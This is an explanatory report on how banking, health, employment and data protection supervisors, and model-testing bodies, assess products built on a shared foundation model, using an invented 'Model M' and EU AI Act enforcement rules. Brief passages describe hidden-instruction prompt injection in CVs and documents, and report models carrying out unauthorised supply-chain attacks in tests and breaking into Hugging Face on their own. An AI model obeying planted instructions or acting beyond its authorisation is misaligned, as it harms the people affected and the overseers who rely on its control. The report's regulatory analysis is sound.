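# How Sector Regulators Assess a Shared Foundation Model

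## One foundation model, many products and several supervisors

A foundation model is a large AI model that one company trains for many uses and that other companies build into their own products. The model behind a general chatbot may also sort job applications, draft replies to a bank's customers or summarise a patient's symptoms for a nurse. These uses mostly fall under different public authorities. A banking supervisor oversees the bank, for example, and a medical device regulator oversees the clinical software. Each authority has to assess a product whose most important component comes from a company it often does not regulate.

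### What the model is and how it reaches the public

For years, each AI system these supervisors encountered did one job. A lender, for example, trained a system on records of old loans and their outcomes to predict whether the next borrower would repay. A foundation model is not trained for a specific job. Its developer hides words in an enormous body of text and trains the model to fill them in, a method called self-supervision because the text itself supplies the right answers. The model forms an internal representation of language that can be used for tasks that were not part of its training. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) treat the absence of a specific task as the most important characteristic of such models. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, calls them "general-purpose AI models"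 and defines them similarly, as models that have significant generality, can competently perform many distinct tasks and can be integrated into a variety of other systems.

A firm can adapt such a model by fine-tuning, which means training it further on the firm's own examples, or just by prompting, which means writing instructions that the model receives with each request. Wang and colleagues point out that the firm doesn't need to know how the developer built the model, and the developer doesn't need to know what the firm wants it for. This is convenient for both, but it causes much of the supervisors' difficulty.

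Four parties are usually involved in putting a foundation model to use. The developer trains the model. A cloud host runs it on its servers and sells access, although some developers do their own hosting. Anyone can also download and run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published. The product maker chooses a version of the model and adds prompts, data sources, filters and settings, which together with the version make up the product's configuration. The deployer, such as a bank, hospital or employer, then uses the product on real people.

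The roles can overlap. A bank that builds its own tool is both product maker and deployer, and under the AI Act a deployer that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose takes on the legal duties of a provider (the Act's term for the product maker). Liability is also hard to assign. Under the American "component parts doctrine", the supplier of a part is liable for harm only if the part itself is defective, if its integration makes it defective, or if the supplier participated substantially in the integration. Wang and colleagues argue that the doctrine presupposes a part that stays recognisable inside the finished product. After fine-tuning, nobody can cleanly separate the model's contribution from the adapter's.

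### Model M, an invented example

Model M and the companies and products around it are fictional. M's developer sells access to the model through a cloud host and also sells two finished products under its own name.

| Product built on Model M | Product maker | Deployer | Supervisor most directly concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan assistant, which questions applicants and drafts a recommendation for the loan officer | A bank | The same bank | Banking supervisor |
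| Clinical triage tool, which proposes how urgently a patient needs to be seen | A medical device maker | Hospitals | Health regulator |
| CV-screening tool, which ranks job applications | An HR software firm | Employers | Employment regulator |
| General chatbot | M's developer | None; the public uses it directly | Data protection authority |
| Hiring product, which scores applicants | M's developer | Employers | Employment regulator |

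The data protection authority appears once in the table but has an interest in all five products, because they all handle personal data. The table includes the developer's own two products because EU law divides enforcement differently when one company makes both the model and the product.

### What the four kinds of supervisor protect, and when they act

A banking supervisor oversees the soundness of banks and the fair treatment of borrowers. Some countries split this work. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority handles soundness and the Financial Conduct Authority handles the treatment of customers. Supervisors continuously examine how a bank controls its risks, including the loan assistant, but they don't normally approve software before the bank uses it.

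Health regulators assess whether a product is safe and effective, and they require this assessment before sale for devices that could do serious harm. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration reviews the maker's evidence itself. In the EU, much of this work falls to notified bodies, which are certifiers designated by a government, while national authorities police devices already on the market. If the triage tool counts as a medical device, it has to pass this assessment before any hospital can buy it.

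Data protection authorities enforce personal data law across sectors, which in the EU is chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They may open an investigation at any point in a product's life, on their own initiative or after a complaint. Of the four kinds of supervisor, they have the mandate that most clearly covers the developer and the training run, because M's training text very probably contained information about identifiable people.

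Employment regulators protect the equal treatment of applicants and workers, and they mostly act late. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission typically starts from a charge that an applicant or worker has filed. In much of Europe, equality bodies, labour inspectorates and courts do this work. Applicants whom the CV-screening tool ranks low rarely learn why, or even that software ranked them, so the tool may run for years before anyone complains. By then the developer may have replaced the version of M that produced the rankings.

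### The bodies that test the model itself

None of these supervisors is responsible for studying M itself. Three public bodies do that kind of work, and their powers differ considerably.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the supervisor that can compel a developer. The Commission created it by a decision of 24 January 2024. According to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), it is the only authority in the Union that supervises developers of general-purpose models, and it can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office can request information and run its own evaluations. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler dates the first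 formal requests to 24 August.

The European AI Office has modest capacity. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists more than 125 staff, but they are spread across six units, several of which promote the use of AI. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people just before enforcement began. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them.

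The UK's AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, is a research organisation, not a regulator. It tests leading models before and after release, and reports having £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its early access depends on developers' cooperation and, as became clear in 2026, on the US government. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, then withdrawn the request. On 12 October, the British government confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models.

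The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. The name change appears to follow from a September 2026 executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Much of the center's published work still carries the old initials.

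The center works through voluntary agreements. Its risk evaluations are largely limited to national security concerns such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. It signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later added Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

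The center is also short of money and independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, put the budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. According to the report, the center had no permanent leader, its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and it had stopped publishing its research. The claim about publishing may be too broad, because NIST lists guidance on handling incidents that the center issued under its new name.

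All three bodies concentrate on what a model could do in the worst case. In September 2026, the UK's AI minister cited a typical result in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). The length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and most recent models were well above that trend. A banking supervisor who worries about attacks on banks can use that number, but it doesn't help in deciding whether the loan assistant quotes the right interest rate or treats similar borrowers alike.

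### Testing the model and testing the product

A model-level evaluation examines the foundation model apart from any product. A product-level evaluation examines the finished product in the configuration people will use and for its intended purpose. A fault that is obvious in one evaluation may not show up in the other.

Suppose M follows instructions hidden in the documents it processes, such as a line of white text on a white page. A tester can discover this by testing M alone. The fault may then appear in every product on the list. A job applicant could hide a line in a CV asking to be ranked first, and a borrower could do something similar in a bank statement. Model-level testing finds real faults of this general kind. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software or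 services that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Suppose instead that the HR firm's prompt tells M to prefer unbroken work histories. M follows this instruction, and the CV-screening tool marks down people who took time off to look after children, most of them women. No test of M by itself could reveal this, because the fault lies in the HR firm's instruction and its effect on a particular pool of applicants. Someone has to run the whole tool on realistic applications and compare the results for men and women.

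Wang and colleagues explain why the second kind of fault is hard to catch early. Tests of a task-specific system have a clear target, a bounded set of inputs and results that other testers can reproduce. All three are weaker for a foundation model. Testers fall back on benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning, which often have only a tenuous link to performance in a real job, and a change of prompt or fine-tuning can make the same model behave quite differently on what looks like the same task. Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should generally focus on uses and consequences, and set rules by a model's technical properties only as a last resort.

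McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) reach a similar view from safety engineering in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, which calls model-level work "upstream" and assessment in context "downstream". A humanoid robot in a care home, for example, must limit its force near frail people who move unpredictably. If the same robot works in a factory, the main safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near. Car makers have tried to assess components apart from any particular use, as an industry standard allows. One of the three engineers advised on such an assessment of an electric motor, which might drive each wheel separately, the rear axle, or some combination. Working through every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual car, and a foundation model has far more possible uses than a motor.

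Model-level testing is still needed. McDermid and colleagues also discuss common mode failures, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. Five products built on Model M could fail in this way, and a supervisor who looks only at loan assistants cannot see that the triage tool has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues allow for model-level rules where the risk is severe and plausible, where it comes from the technology itself, and where rules about uses would be impractical. Their case against model-level evaluation is strong for discrimination, which depends on who applies and how the employer uses the ranking, but much weaker for help with cyberattacks, where a capable model may be most of what an attacker needs.

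### Where the supervisors run into difficulty

The developer knows more about M than any supervisor does. It has the training data, records of internal tests and a list of known failures. The bank, the device maker and the HR firm may have little more than access to the model and its system card, in which the developer reports the model's tests, limits and safeguards. The AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to document certain information and provide it to authorities or to the firms that build on the models, and the European Commission has opened a channel through which those firms can report a developer that breaks the rules. A health regulator in the US or the UK cannot rely on either. The developer also knows little about how a hospital has configured the triage tool, so even a candid developer could not tell a supervisor whether the product is safe.

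Different organisations also repeat the same work. Device regulators in the EU, the UK and the US may each want to know what data M trained on, how often it invents facts and how much notice the developer gives before changing it. The bank's supervisor and the employers who buy the two hiring products will want to know much of this as well. Some of the repetition is useful, since a second independent tester sometimes catches what the first one missed. But much of it consists of asking the same developer the same questions, and the authorities that ask them have few people who can judge the answers.

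Results can also conflict. Suppose a notified body certifies the triage tool on good clinical evidence, and a data protection authority later finds that the developer trained M unlawfully. Both findings may be correct, because they concern different questions, and neither authority ranks above the other. The hospital would then have a valid certificate for the tool and a serious legal reason to stop using it. Wang and colleagues raise a similar problem. They ask how EU regulators should treat a firm that fine-tunes a model for a local purpose when another developer trained that model unlawfully on Europeans' personal data.

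## Settling which supervisor may judge the model and which the product

Before anyone assesses a product built on Model M, the authorities have to settle who is responsible for assessing it. In the EU, the AI Act mostly determines this. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the Act's rules on who enforces what, with effect from 27 July 2026. The Commission and the Member States share enforcement, which Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls a hybrid model.

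The split applies only to the AI Act. A data protection authority keeps its GDPR powers over everyone involved, and banking and device regulators keep the powers they have under their own laws.

### The model itself

Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce Chapter V, which sets the duties of foundation model developers. The Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office. Developers of the most advanced models have the heaviest duties. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, they must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and assess and mitigate its systemic risks. If M's developer neglects these duties, no national authority can fine it under the Act, however many products in the authority's country run on M.

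A market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act for AI products) may still ask the Commission to use its powers over a developer, under the second paragraph of the provision reproduced in activemind.legal's *Article 88*. The request has to be necessary for the authority's own work and proportionate to it. Article 75(3) adds a route for an authority that cannot finish investigating a product because it lacks information about the model.

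### Products that the model's developer also makes

National authorities supervise most products, but under the new Article 75(1) the AI Office alone enforces the Act for two groups. The first is products that run on a foundation model from the same company or from another company in the same undertaking. In EU competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit that may contain several legally separate companies, so a developer could not avoid the AI Office's supervision by selling a product through a subsidiary. The second is AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act.

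Five kinds of product stay with national authorities even when the same company made the model:

- AI systems related to products under Annex I, a list of EU product safety laws on things such as medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery.
- AI systems for critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water or electricity (point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses).
- AI systems that financial institutions provide, in so far as Article 74(6) applies to them. That paragraph requires a direct connection with the institution's financial services, so a bank's staff canteen assistant would not qualify.
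- AI systems that law enforcement and border management authorities provide.
- AI systems for the administration of justice. Point 8 of Annex III also covers systems meant to influence elections, and the exception leaves those out.

Article 75(1) lists police and border authorities in the same item as financial institutions, and the item ends with the condition that the systems "fall under Article 74(6)", which is about financial institutions only. Under a literal reading, the exception would therefore cover no police or border systems. The legislators probably did not intend this, because an earlier draft, in the Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), attached a condition about financial services law to the financial institutions alone.

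The AI Office's exclusive power covers the maker of a product, and covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the maker or belongs to the same undertaking as the maker. Every other deployer answers to a national authority.

### Model M's products under these rules

| Product | Maker | Who enforces the AI Act against the maker | Who enforces it against the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan assistant | A bank | National financial supervisor | The same supervisor; the bank is also the deployer |
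| Clinical triage tool | A medical device maker | National medical device authority | The same authority |
| CV-screening tool | An HR software firm | National market surveillance authority | The same authority |
| General chatbot | M's developer | AI Office | Not applicable; the public uses it directly |
| Hiring product | M's developer | AI Office | National market surveillance authority |

The loan assistant goes to a national authority because the bank did not develop M. Under Article 74(6), this is the authority that already supervises the bank's financial services. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 74* allows a Member State to choose another body if it ensures coordination. The result would be the same if the bank had trained its own foundation model, because of the exception for financial institutions.

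The division of supervision would change if M's developer made the loan assistant and sold it to the bank. Because the developer is not a financial institution, the AI Office would supervise it as the product's maker, while the financial supervisor would still supervise the bank's use of the product.

Large banks in the euro area also answer to the European Central Bank, but not under the AI Act. In an opinion on the draft Regulation, the European Central Bank (2026) said its mandate is limited to prudential supervision, meaning the safety and soundness of banks. Market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act. A bank with a loan assistant may therefore have one authority examining its credit risk and another examining its compliance with the AI Act, even though both would ordinarily be called financial supervision.

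Article 74(3) assigns the triage tool to the authority that already supervises medical devices, unless the Member State designates another. Emergency patient triage also appears in Annex III, so the tool could be high-risk on two grounds. In that case, the amended Article 43 requires the maker to follow the assessment procedure in device law. Even if M's developer had built the tool, the Annex I exception would have kept it under the device authority.

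The Act has no counterpart to Article 74(6) for employment, so no sector supervisor automatically oversees the CV-screening tool. Each Member State decides which market surveillance authority handles hiring software. It could be the labour inspectorate or, just as easily, a telecoms or consumer regulator with little experience of discrimination cases. Whichever authority the Member State chooses, the equality body keeps its own powers, and Article 77 entitles it to ask the market surveillance authority for documents under the Act.

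### Two hiring tools, two authorities

The HR software firm's CV-screening tool and the developer's hiring product do nearly the same thing with the same model. If both mark down applicants who took time off to look after children, the applicants suffer the same harm. A national authority can investigate the HR firm, but only the AI Office can investigate M's developer over its hiring product. Once the high-risk duties apply, the HR firm will report serious incidents to a national authority. M's developer will report them to the AI Office, which must pass the information on to the authority in the state where the developer or its legal representative is based.

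An employer that buys the developer's hiring product, however, answers to the national authority for how it uses the product. If M's developer used the product to recruit its own engineers, the AI Office would supervise that use too.

A change of ownership can also change the supervisor. If M's developer bought the HR firm, the AI Office would become responsible for the CV-screening tool, even if the tool itself stayed the same. The exceptions prevent such a change for the triage tool.

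Neither hiring tool needs an outside certifier's approval before sale. Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for third-party assessments of the high-risk products it supervises, and notified bodies carry out those assessments on the Commission's behalf. But biometric systems are the only Annex III use that currently requires one. Makers of hiring tools check their own compliance, so the authority will normally make its first independent check after the product is on sale.

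### Asking the AI Office to act

A national authority may suspect that the hiring product breaks the Act but have no power over its maker. Article 75(2a) then allows it to ask the AI Office to assess the matter. The authority needs "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for its suspicion, and the request must contain at least:

- the name of the provider or deployer concerned;
- the relevant facts, the provisions allegedly infringed and the reasons for suspecting an infringement, with its negative effects where applicable;
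- the name of the authority making the request.

The request goes through the Member State's single point of contact, which each state must designate under the Act. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply without undue delay, within four months. In its reply, the AI Office must say either that it intends to use its powers or why it will not. The four-month limit applies only to this decision, and an investigation has no deadline. If the AI Office proceeds, it must keep the contact point informed of major developments and the outcome.

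Some Member States may lack a single point of contact, and without one they would have trouble using Article 75(2a). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) cites a European Parliament briefing, according to which only eight had notified the Commission of theirs by March 2026, although the deadline was 2 August 2025. More may have done so since.

If the AI Office declines, the national authority receives only its reasons and cannot take over the case under the Regulation. The authority can send another request if it finds new evidence, since nothing in the provision rules this out. Article 75a(2) also mentions a request from an authority that "has reason to suspect" an infringement, but sets no time limit for the reply. The authority can examine the employers that use the product, which may reveal a good deal about how the product behaves. An equality body or data protection authority can open a case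 under its own law, even against M's developer where that law applies to it. None of these steps allows a national authority to order the developer to change the hiring product under the AI Act.

### What authorities can enforce before the high-risk duties begin

The rules most relevant to a biased hiring tool do not apply yet. Chapter III of the Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep documentation, ensure accuracy and allow for human oversight. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include recruitment and the credit assessment of individuals, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. For a triage tool that is high-risk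 on both grounds, the Regulation sets the procedure but not which date applies.

Products already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The date on which the first unit of a type and model was sold or put into service counts for all later units. An HR firm could therefore launch its tool in November 2027 and stay outside the high-risk rules until the design changed significantly. Much will then depend on whether replacing one version of M with the next is a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may include a triage tool in public hospitals.

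Until then, authorities can enforce fewer rules. The Act's bans, including one on inferring workers' emotions in most circumstances, have applied since 2 February 2025. Since 2 December 2026 they also cover systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, where the maker intended this or failed to take reasonable precautions against it. The AI Office would enforce that ban against the general chatbot. Since 2 August 2026, makers of AI systems, including the chatbot and the loan assistant, have had to ensure that people know when they are dealing with AI.

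Other law applies throughout. If the CV-screening tool disadvantages women today, applicants and equality bodies will have to rely on discrimination law, and data protection authorities on the GDPR. The AI Office's exclusive power already extends to the developer's hiring product, but until December 2027 it covers few of the duties worth enforcing.

### The UK and the US

The UK has no equivalent of Article 88 or Article 75. Existing regulators apply existing law to AI in their own fields. The Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority would look at the loan assistant, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency would look at the triage tool if it counts as a medical device. Both hiring tools would fall under data protection law and the Equality Act 2010, even though M's developer made one and an HR firm made the other. Applicants mostly enforce the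 Equality Act through employment tribunals.

No British regulator's remit covers foundation models as such. The data protection regulator comes closest. The AI Security Institute may test the model, but it cannot order the developer to change anything.

In the US, federal agencies mostly reach the model through a firm or product they already regulate. The Food and Drug Administration would treat M as a component of the triage software. Banking agencies would examine the bank and its control over M, and their guidance on model risk is addressed to banks. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission would normally start with the employer, because it is contested whether discrimination law also covers the software vendor. The Federal Trade Commission can act against almost any company, including M's developer, for unfair or deceptive practices, but that power long predates foundation models and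 sets no standard for their performance.

California's Senate Bill 53 places duties on the developers of frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes those duties as attaching to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", categories that do not include a loan assistant quoting the wrong interest rate.

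### How few rules address the model

The EU is unusual in having a supervisor for the model. Schwab and colleagues examined laws, guidance, strategies and proposals in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one and excluding the US and China. They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain systems or uses, and reporting serious incidents. If a jurisdiction had no provision, they recorded that as a finding.

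Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the areas, but only 22% of all the provisions are binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample places a binding duty on a model developer to evaluate its model. Binding duties mostly fall on deployers, purchasers, platforms and firms that a regulator already supervises. About four in five of the responsible bodies received their mandates before general-purpose AI became a subject of regulation. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models have the power to act on the results.

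The mapping is a working paper with data up to 30 July 2026. It counts provisions without weighing their importance, and a single strict law may do more than twenty strategies. But the absence of any binding evaluation duty outside the EU does not depend on how provisions are counted. In countries without such a duty, a health or banking regulator that wants to know how M behaves has to ask the developer, ask a body that tests models by agreement, or test the product itself.

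### The argument over central and sector supervision

In November 2025, the Commission proposed giving the AI Office exclusive power over developers' own products, with products under Annex I as the only exception. The legislators gave their reasons in the recitals that precede the Regulation's articles. The Commission already had sole authority over the models, and the legislators expected supervision to be more coherent and effective if the Commission also oversaw the products that the same companies build on them. They also wanted to avoid overlaps and inconsistent interpretations in national and sector enforcement. They added that the Commission already supervises large platforms under the Digital Services Act, and that these platforms could cause "complex and large societal harms".

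The case for supervision by the AI Office is strongest when a fault lies in the model. If M obeys instructions hidden in documents, the AI Office can question the developer about M, the chatbot and the hiring product together, and the developer's engineers can fix the fault in all three. Otherwise, twenty-seven national authorities would each have to discover the fault and might order different remedies. A decision by the AI Office also applies across the Union.

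The case is weaker for faults that come from the setting where people use a product. Recital 31 supports this in part, since it justifies the exceptions chiefly by the existence of "specific sectoral supervision". Banks had raised the problem early. *Europe's new AI Act threatens supervisory 'chaos' for banks* (Clancy, 2024) reported a policy-maker's warning that the Commission's new role could conflict with the European Central Bank's rules on model risk. The exception for financial institutions removes much of that danger when a bank builds its own product, but does not help when it buys one from M's developer.

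Hiring has no such exception, and the risk does not seem to justify the difference, since discrimination is about as much of a risk whether the software comes from M's developer or from an HR firm. The AI Office can appoint experts from national authorities if those authorities agree, which may make up for some of the knowledge it lacks. Even so, supervision is divided by company structure. This rule is easy to apply, which helps both firms and authorities, but company structure is a poor guide to which supervisor is best placed to judge the product.

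Even with a sector regulator in charge, supervisors may disagree. The European Central Bank warned that a prudential supervisor and a market surveillance authority may give a bank conflicting guidance on closely linked credit models, probably at different times. It wanted a clear legal basis for passing information to the market surveillance authorities, but conceded that better information sharing would not entirely remove the conflict.

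Parliament wanted to go beyond the exceptions and end the AI Office's exclusive power, so that national authorities could step in when the office took no action. The Council of the European Union recorded this as the only difference between the two institutions' positions on the office's powers, and noted that Parliament's version would need further work on how national and central action fit together. The objection was fair, but the problem could be solved. In EU competition law, national authorities may act until the Commission opens proceedings, and then lose their competence in the case. The final Regulation keeps the power exclusive and leaves national authorities with the request route.

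Parliament also proposed moving all the product laws in Annex I to a part of the annex where the AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply directly and sector law takes over. The Council's presidency found no support for this among the Member States and argued that it would largely exempt products such as medical devices from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future. The legislators moved only machinery. For the remaining laws, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where sector law may apply instead of AI Act requirements because it protects people at least as well. The triage tool therefore stays under both device law and the AI Act, but its maker does not yet know how much of each will apply.

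The drawbacks of exclusivity depend on whether the AI Office has the capacity to act. The 36-person evaluation unit that Stan reported has to cover both the models and the developers' own products. The Act requires that the office have adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the clause guarantees no money. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

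A case from July 2026 also worried Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act. OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. According to 高, Benifei complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. He concluded that the office should use its powers more actively. The incident could also support Parliament's failed amendment, although a national authority would have had no better access to OpenAI's internal tests.

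Data protection authorities raised a narrower concern in their joint opinion on the proposal. They welcomed cooperation between the AI Office and national AI authorities but asked for a clear role for themselves, Mondaq reported. Parliament's draft would have obliged the office to coordinate closely with them whenever personal data were involved. The final Article 75 contains only a general duty to consult, where appropriate, the authorities that help to apply the AI Act. A data protection authority may therefore investigate M's developer over the general chatbot while the AI Office examines the same product, with no specific rule in that article on how the two should work together.

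## Getting information about the model from its developer

Any authority responsible for a product built on Model M soon needs facts that only M's developer has. A sector supervisor can make a bank or device maker hand over all its documents and still not learn what text the developer used to train M.

### What a supervisor needs to know

| Information | What the supervisor uses it for | Who holds it |
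|---|---|---|
| Sources and selection of the training data | Judging whether the developer used personal data lawfully, and which groups or languages the data cover poorly | Developer |
| Known failures | Deciding what to test | Developer, for M in general; product maker and deployer, for complaints about the product |
| Test results by subgroup | Seeing whether results are worse for women, older people or speakers of a minority language | Developer, for general tests; product maker, for the finished product |
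| Safeguards | Knowing which harmful outputs a filter blocks, and whose filter it is | Developer, cloud host and product maker, each for its own filters |
| Update plans | Judging how long a test result will describe the product in use | Developer, sometimes the cloud host |
| The product's configuration | Repeating a test under real conditions | Product maker |

Some of this information may not exist. If the developer never compared how M handles men's and women's symptoms, a regulator can't get that comparison by demanding documents, and someone would have to run the test.

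The developer's records matter most for rare failures. Suppose M gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations about chest pain. A health regulator that tests the triage tool on 1,000 such conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous advice (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.905). If M handles ten million such conversations across all its products, it will give dangerous advice about a thousand times, and a developer that examines its records could find the problem.

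### What is missing when only the product maker can answer

On paper, EU authorities have strong powers over product makers. Article 74(12) of the AI Act, as amended and reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the maker of a high-risk system to give market surveillance authorities full access to its documentation and to the data sets used to train, validate and test the system. Article 74(13) also gives an authority access to the source code if it needs the code to assess conformity and has exhausted tests based on the maker's data and documentation or found them insufficient.

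Suppose that in 2028 a national authority suspects that the CV-screening tool ranks applicants with foreign qualifications too low. The HR firm hands over its prompt, its test data and its code, which mostly sends each CV to M and sorts what comes back. The authority can test the tool on pairs of CVs that differ only in where the applicant studied, and this may be enough to prove that these applicants are disadvantaged. It still can't tell whether the fault comes from the HR firm's prompt or from M. The firm can quickly rewrite a faulty prompt, but if the fault is in M, the firm can only work around it or change models, and other hiring tools built on M may have the same fault.

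American device makers face the same gap. The buyer of a model may be unable to see how the developer trained and evaluated it, or its architecture, limitations and updates, according to *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the health law firm Hall Render's summary of the US Food and Drug Administration's recent thinking. A bought model also comes with its own content policies and refusal behavior, so the triage tool's maker might discover only in use that M declines to discuss overdoses.

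### System cards and the Transparency Index

Anyone can read a developer's system card, and producing one places little burden on the developer, who decides what goes into it. Cards for leading models concentrate on general benchmarks and severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and seldom cover specific uses such as triage or lending.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led from Stanford University, measures how much developers disclose about their models, their training and their effects. Each company gets one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored thirteen companies. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The companies disclosed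 least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release.

The drop overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because the 2025 edition used new indicators and covered several companies for the first time. The low scores on training data matter more to a supervisor, since that information is the hardest to recover by testing. IBM's score also suggests that companies are choosing not to disclose much of the missing information.

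The index gives a point for disclosure, whatever the disclosure reveals about the model. A company can score well even if its model performs badly for older patients, as long as it publishes that result. A system card helps a sector supervisor decide what to ask next, but does not give the supervisor a right to an answer.

### The documents that Article 53 requires

Article 53 of the AI Act requires M's developer to keep two sets of documents. One is the technical documentation, which the AI Office and national competent authorities can request. It covers training, testing and evaluation results. Annex XI lists its minimum contents, including where the data came from, how the developer selected them and how it checked them for biases.

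The other set goes to product makers. It must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum:

- the tasks the developer intends M to perform and the kinds of system that can include it;
- the acceptable use policy and the licence;
- the release date and the means of distribution;
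- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the technical means needed to build M into a product;
- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the developer curated them.

The list does not include test results (overall or by subgroup), known failures, or notice of updates. A product maker could argue that it cannot understand M's limitations without this information. The developer could reply that the duty is subject to the protection of trade secrets. No court has yet decided how far that protection limits the duty.

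Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its transparency chapter includes a standard form that shows whether each item is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or product makers. Signatories also promise to answer product makers' reasonable requests for more information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. That promise could be more useful to the HR firm than the form, because the firm can ask about things Annex XII does not cover. The code's safety chapter requires a much more detailed report to the AI Office, but only from developers of the most advanced models, and the report is about systemic risks.

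The code is voluntary. When it opened for signature in 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that has not signed the code still has to comply with Article 53 and show the Commission how it does so.

The developer's main work is keeping the documents up to date. Each additional product maker adds little work, because the same documents serve all of them. Developers must also publish a summary of their training content using the AI Office's template, but the summary was designed mainly for copyright holders and is too coarse to show whether a particular patient group is missing.

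A developer does not have to provide either set of documents if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and makes the weights, architecture and usage information public, unless the model presents systemic risks. A product maker can test such a model as much as it likes, but the weights don't reveal the training data. Developers of models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

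The right of request also belongs only to the AI Office and to "national competent authorities", which the Act defines as notifying authorities and market surveillance authorities. An equality body or a data protection authority qualifies only if its government has given it one of those roles. Developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the Union, who must keep the technical documentation available for ten years after the model goes on the market. A qualifying national authority can approach this representative, but only the Commission can fine a developer that refuses a request.

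### Contract terms

A product maker in any country can also negotiate with the developer for information, and this is the main route in the UK and the US. Hall Render advises firms that depend on someone else's model to look at their audit rights, notice of updates, control over versions, help with incidents and plans for losing the service. The FDA has asked what contracts and technical controls device makers could use to detect and respond to a model update, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

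The information a firm can get from the developer depends on its size. M's developer may negotiate disclosure terms with a large bank, which can take its business elsewhere and whose supervisor expects to see such terms. The HR firm probably accepted standard terms on a website. If it buys access through the cloud host, it may have no contract with the developer.

Article 25 of the AI Act will help somewhat once the high-risk duties begin. It will require the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs. The firms will settle the details themselves, so what the maker gets will still depend partly on its bargaining power.

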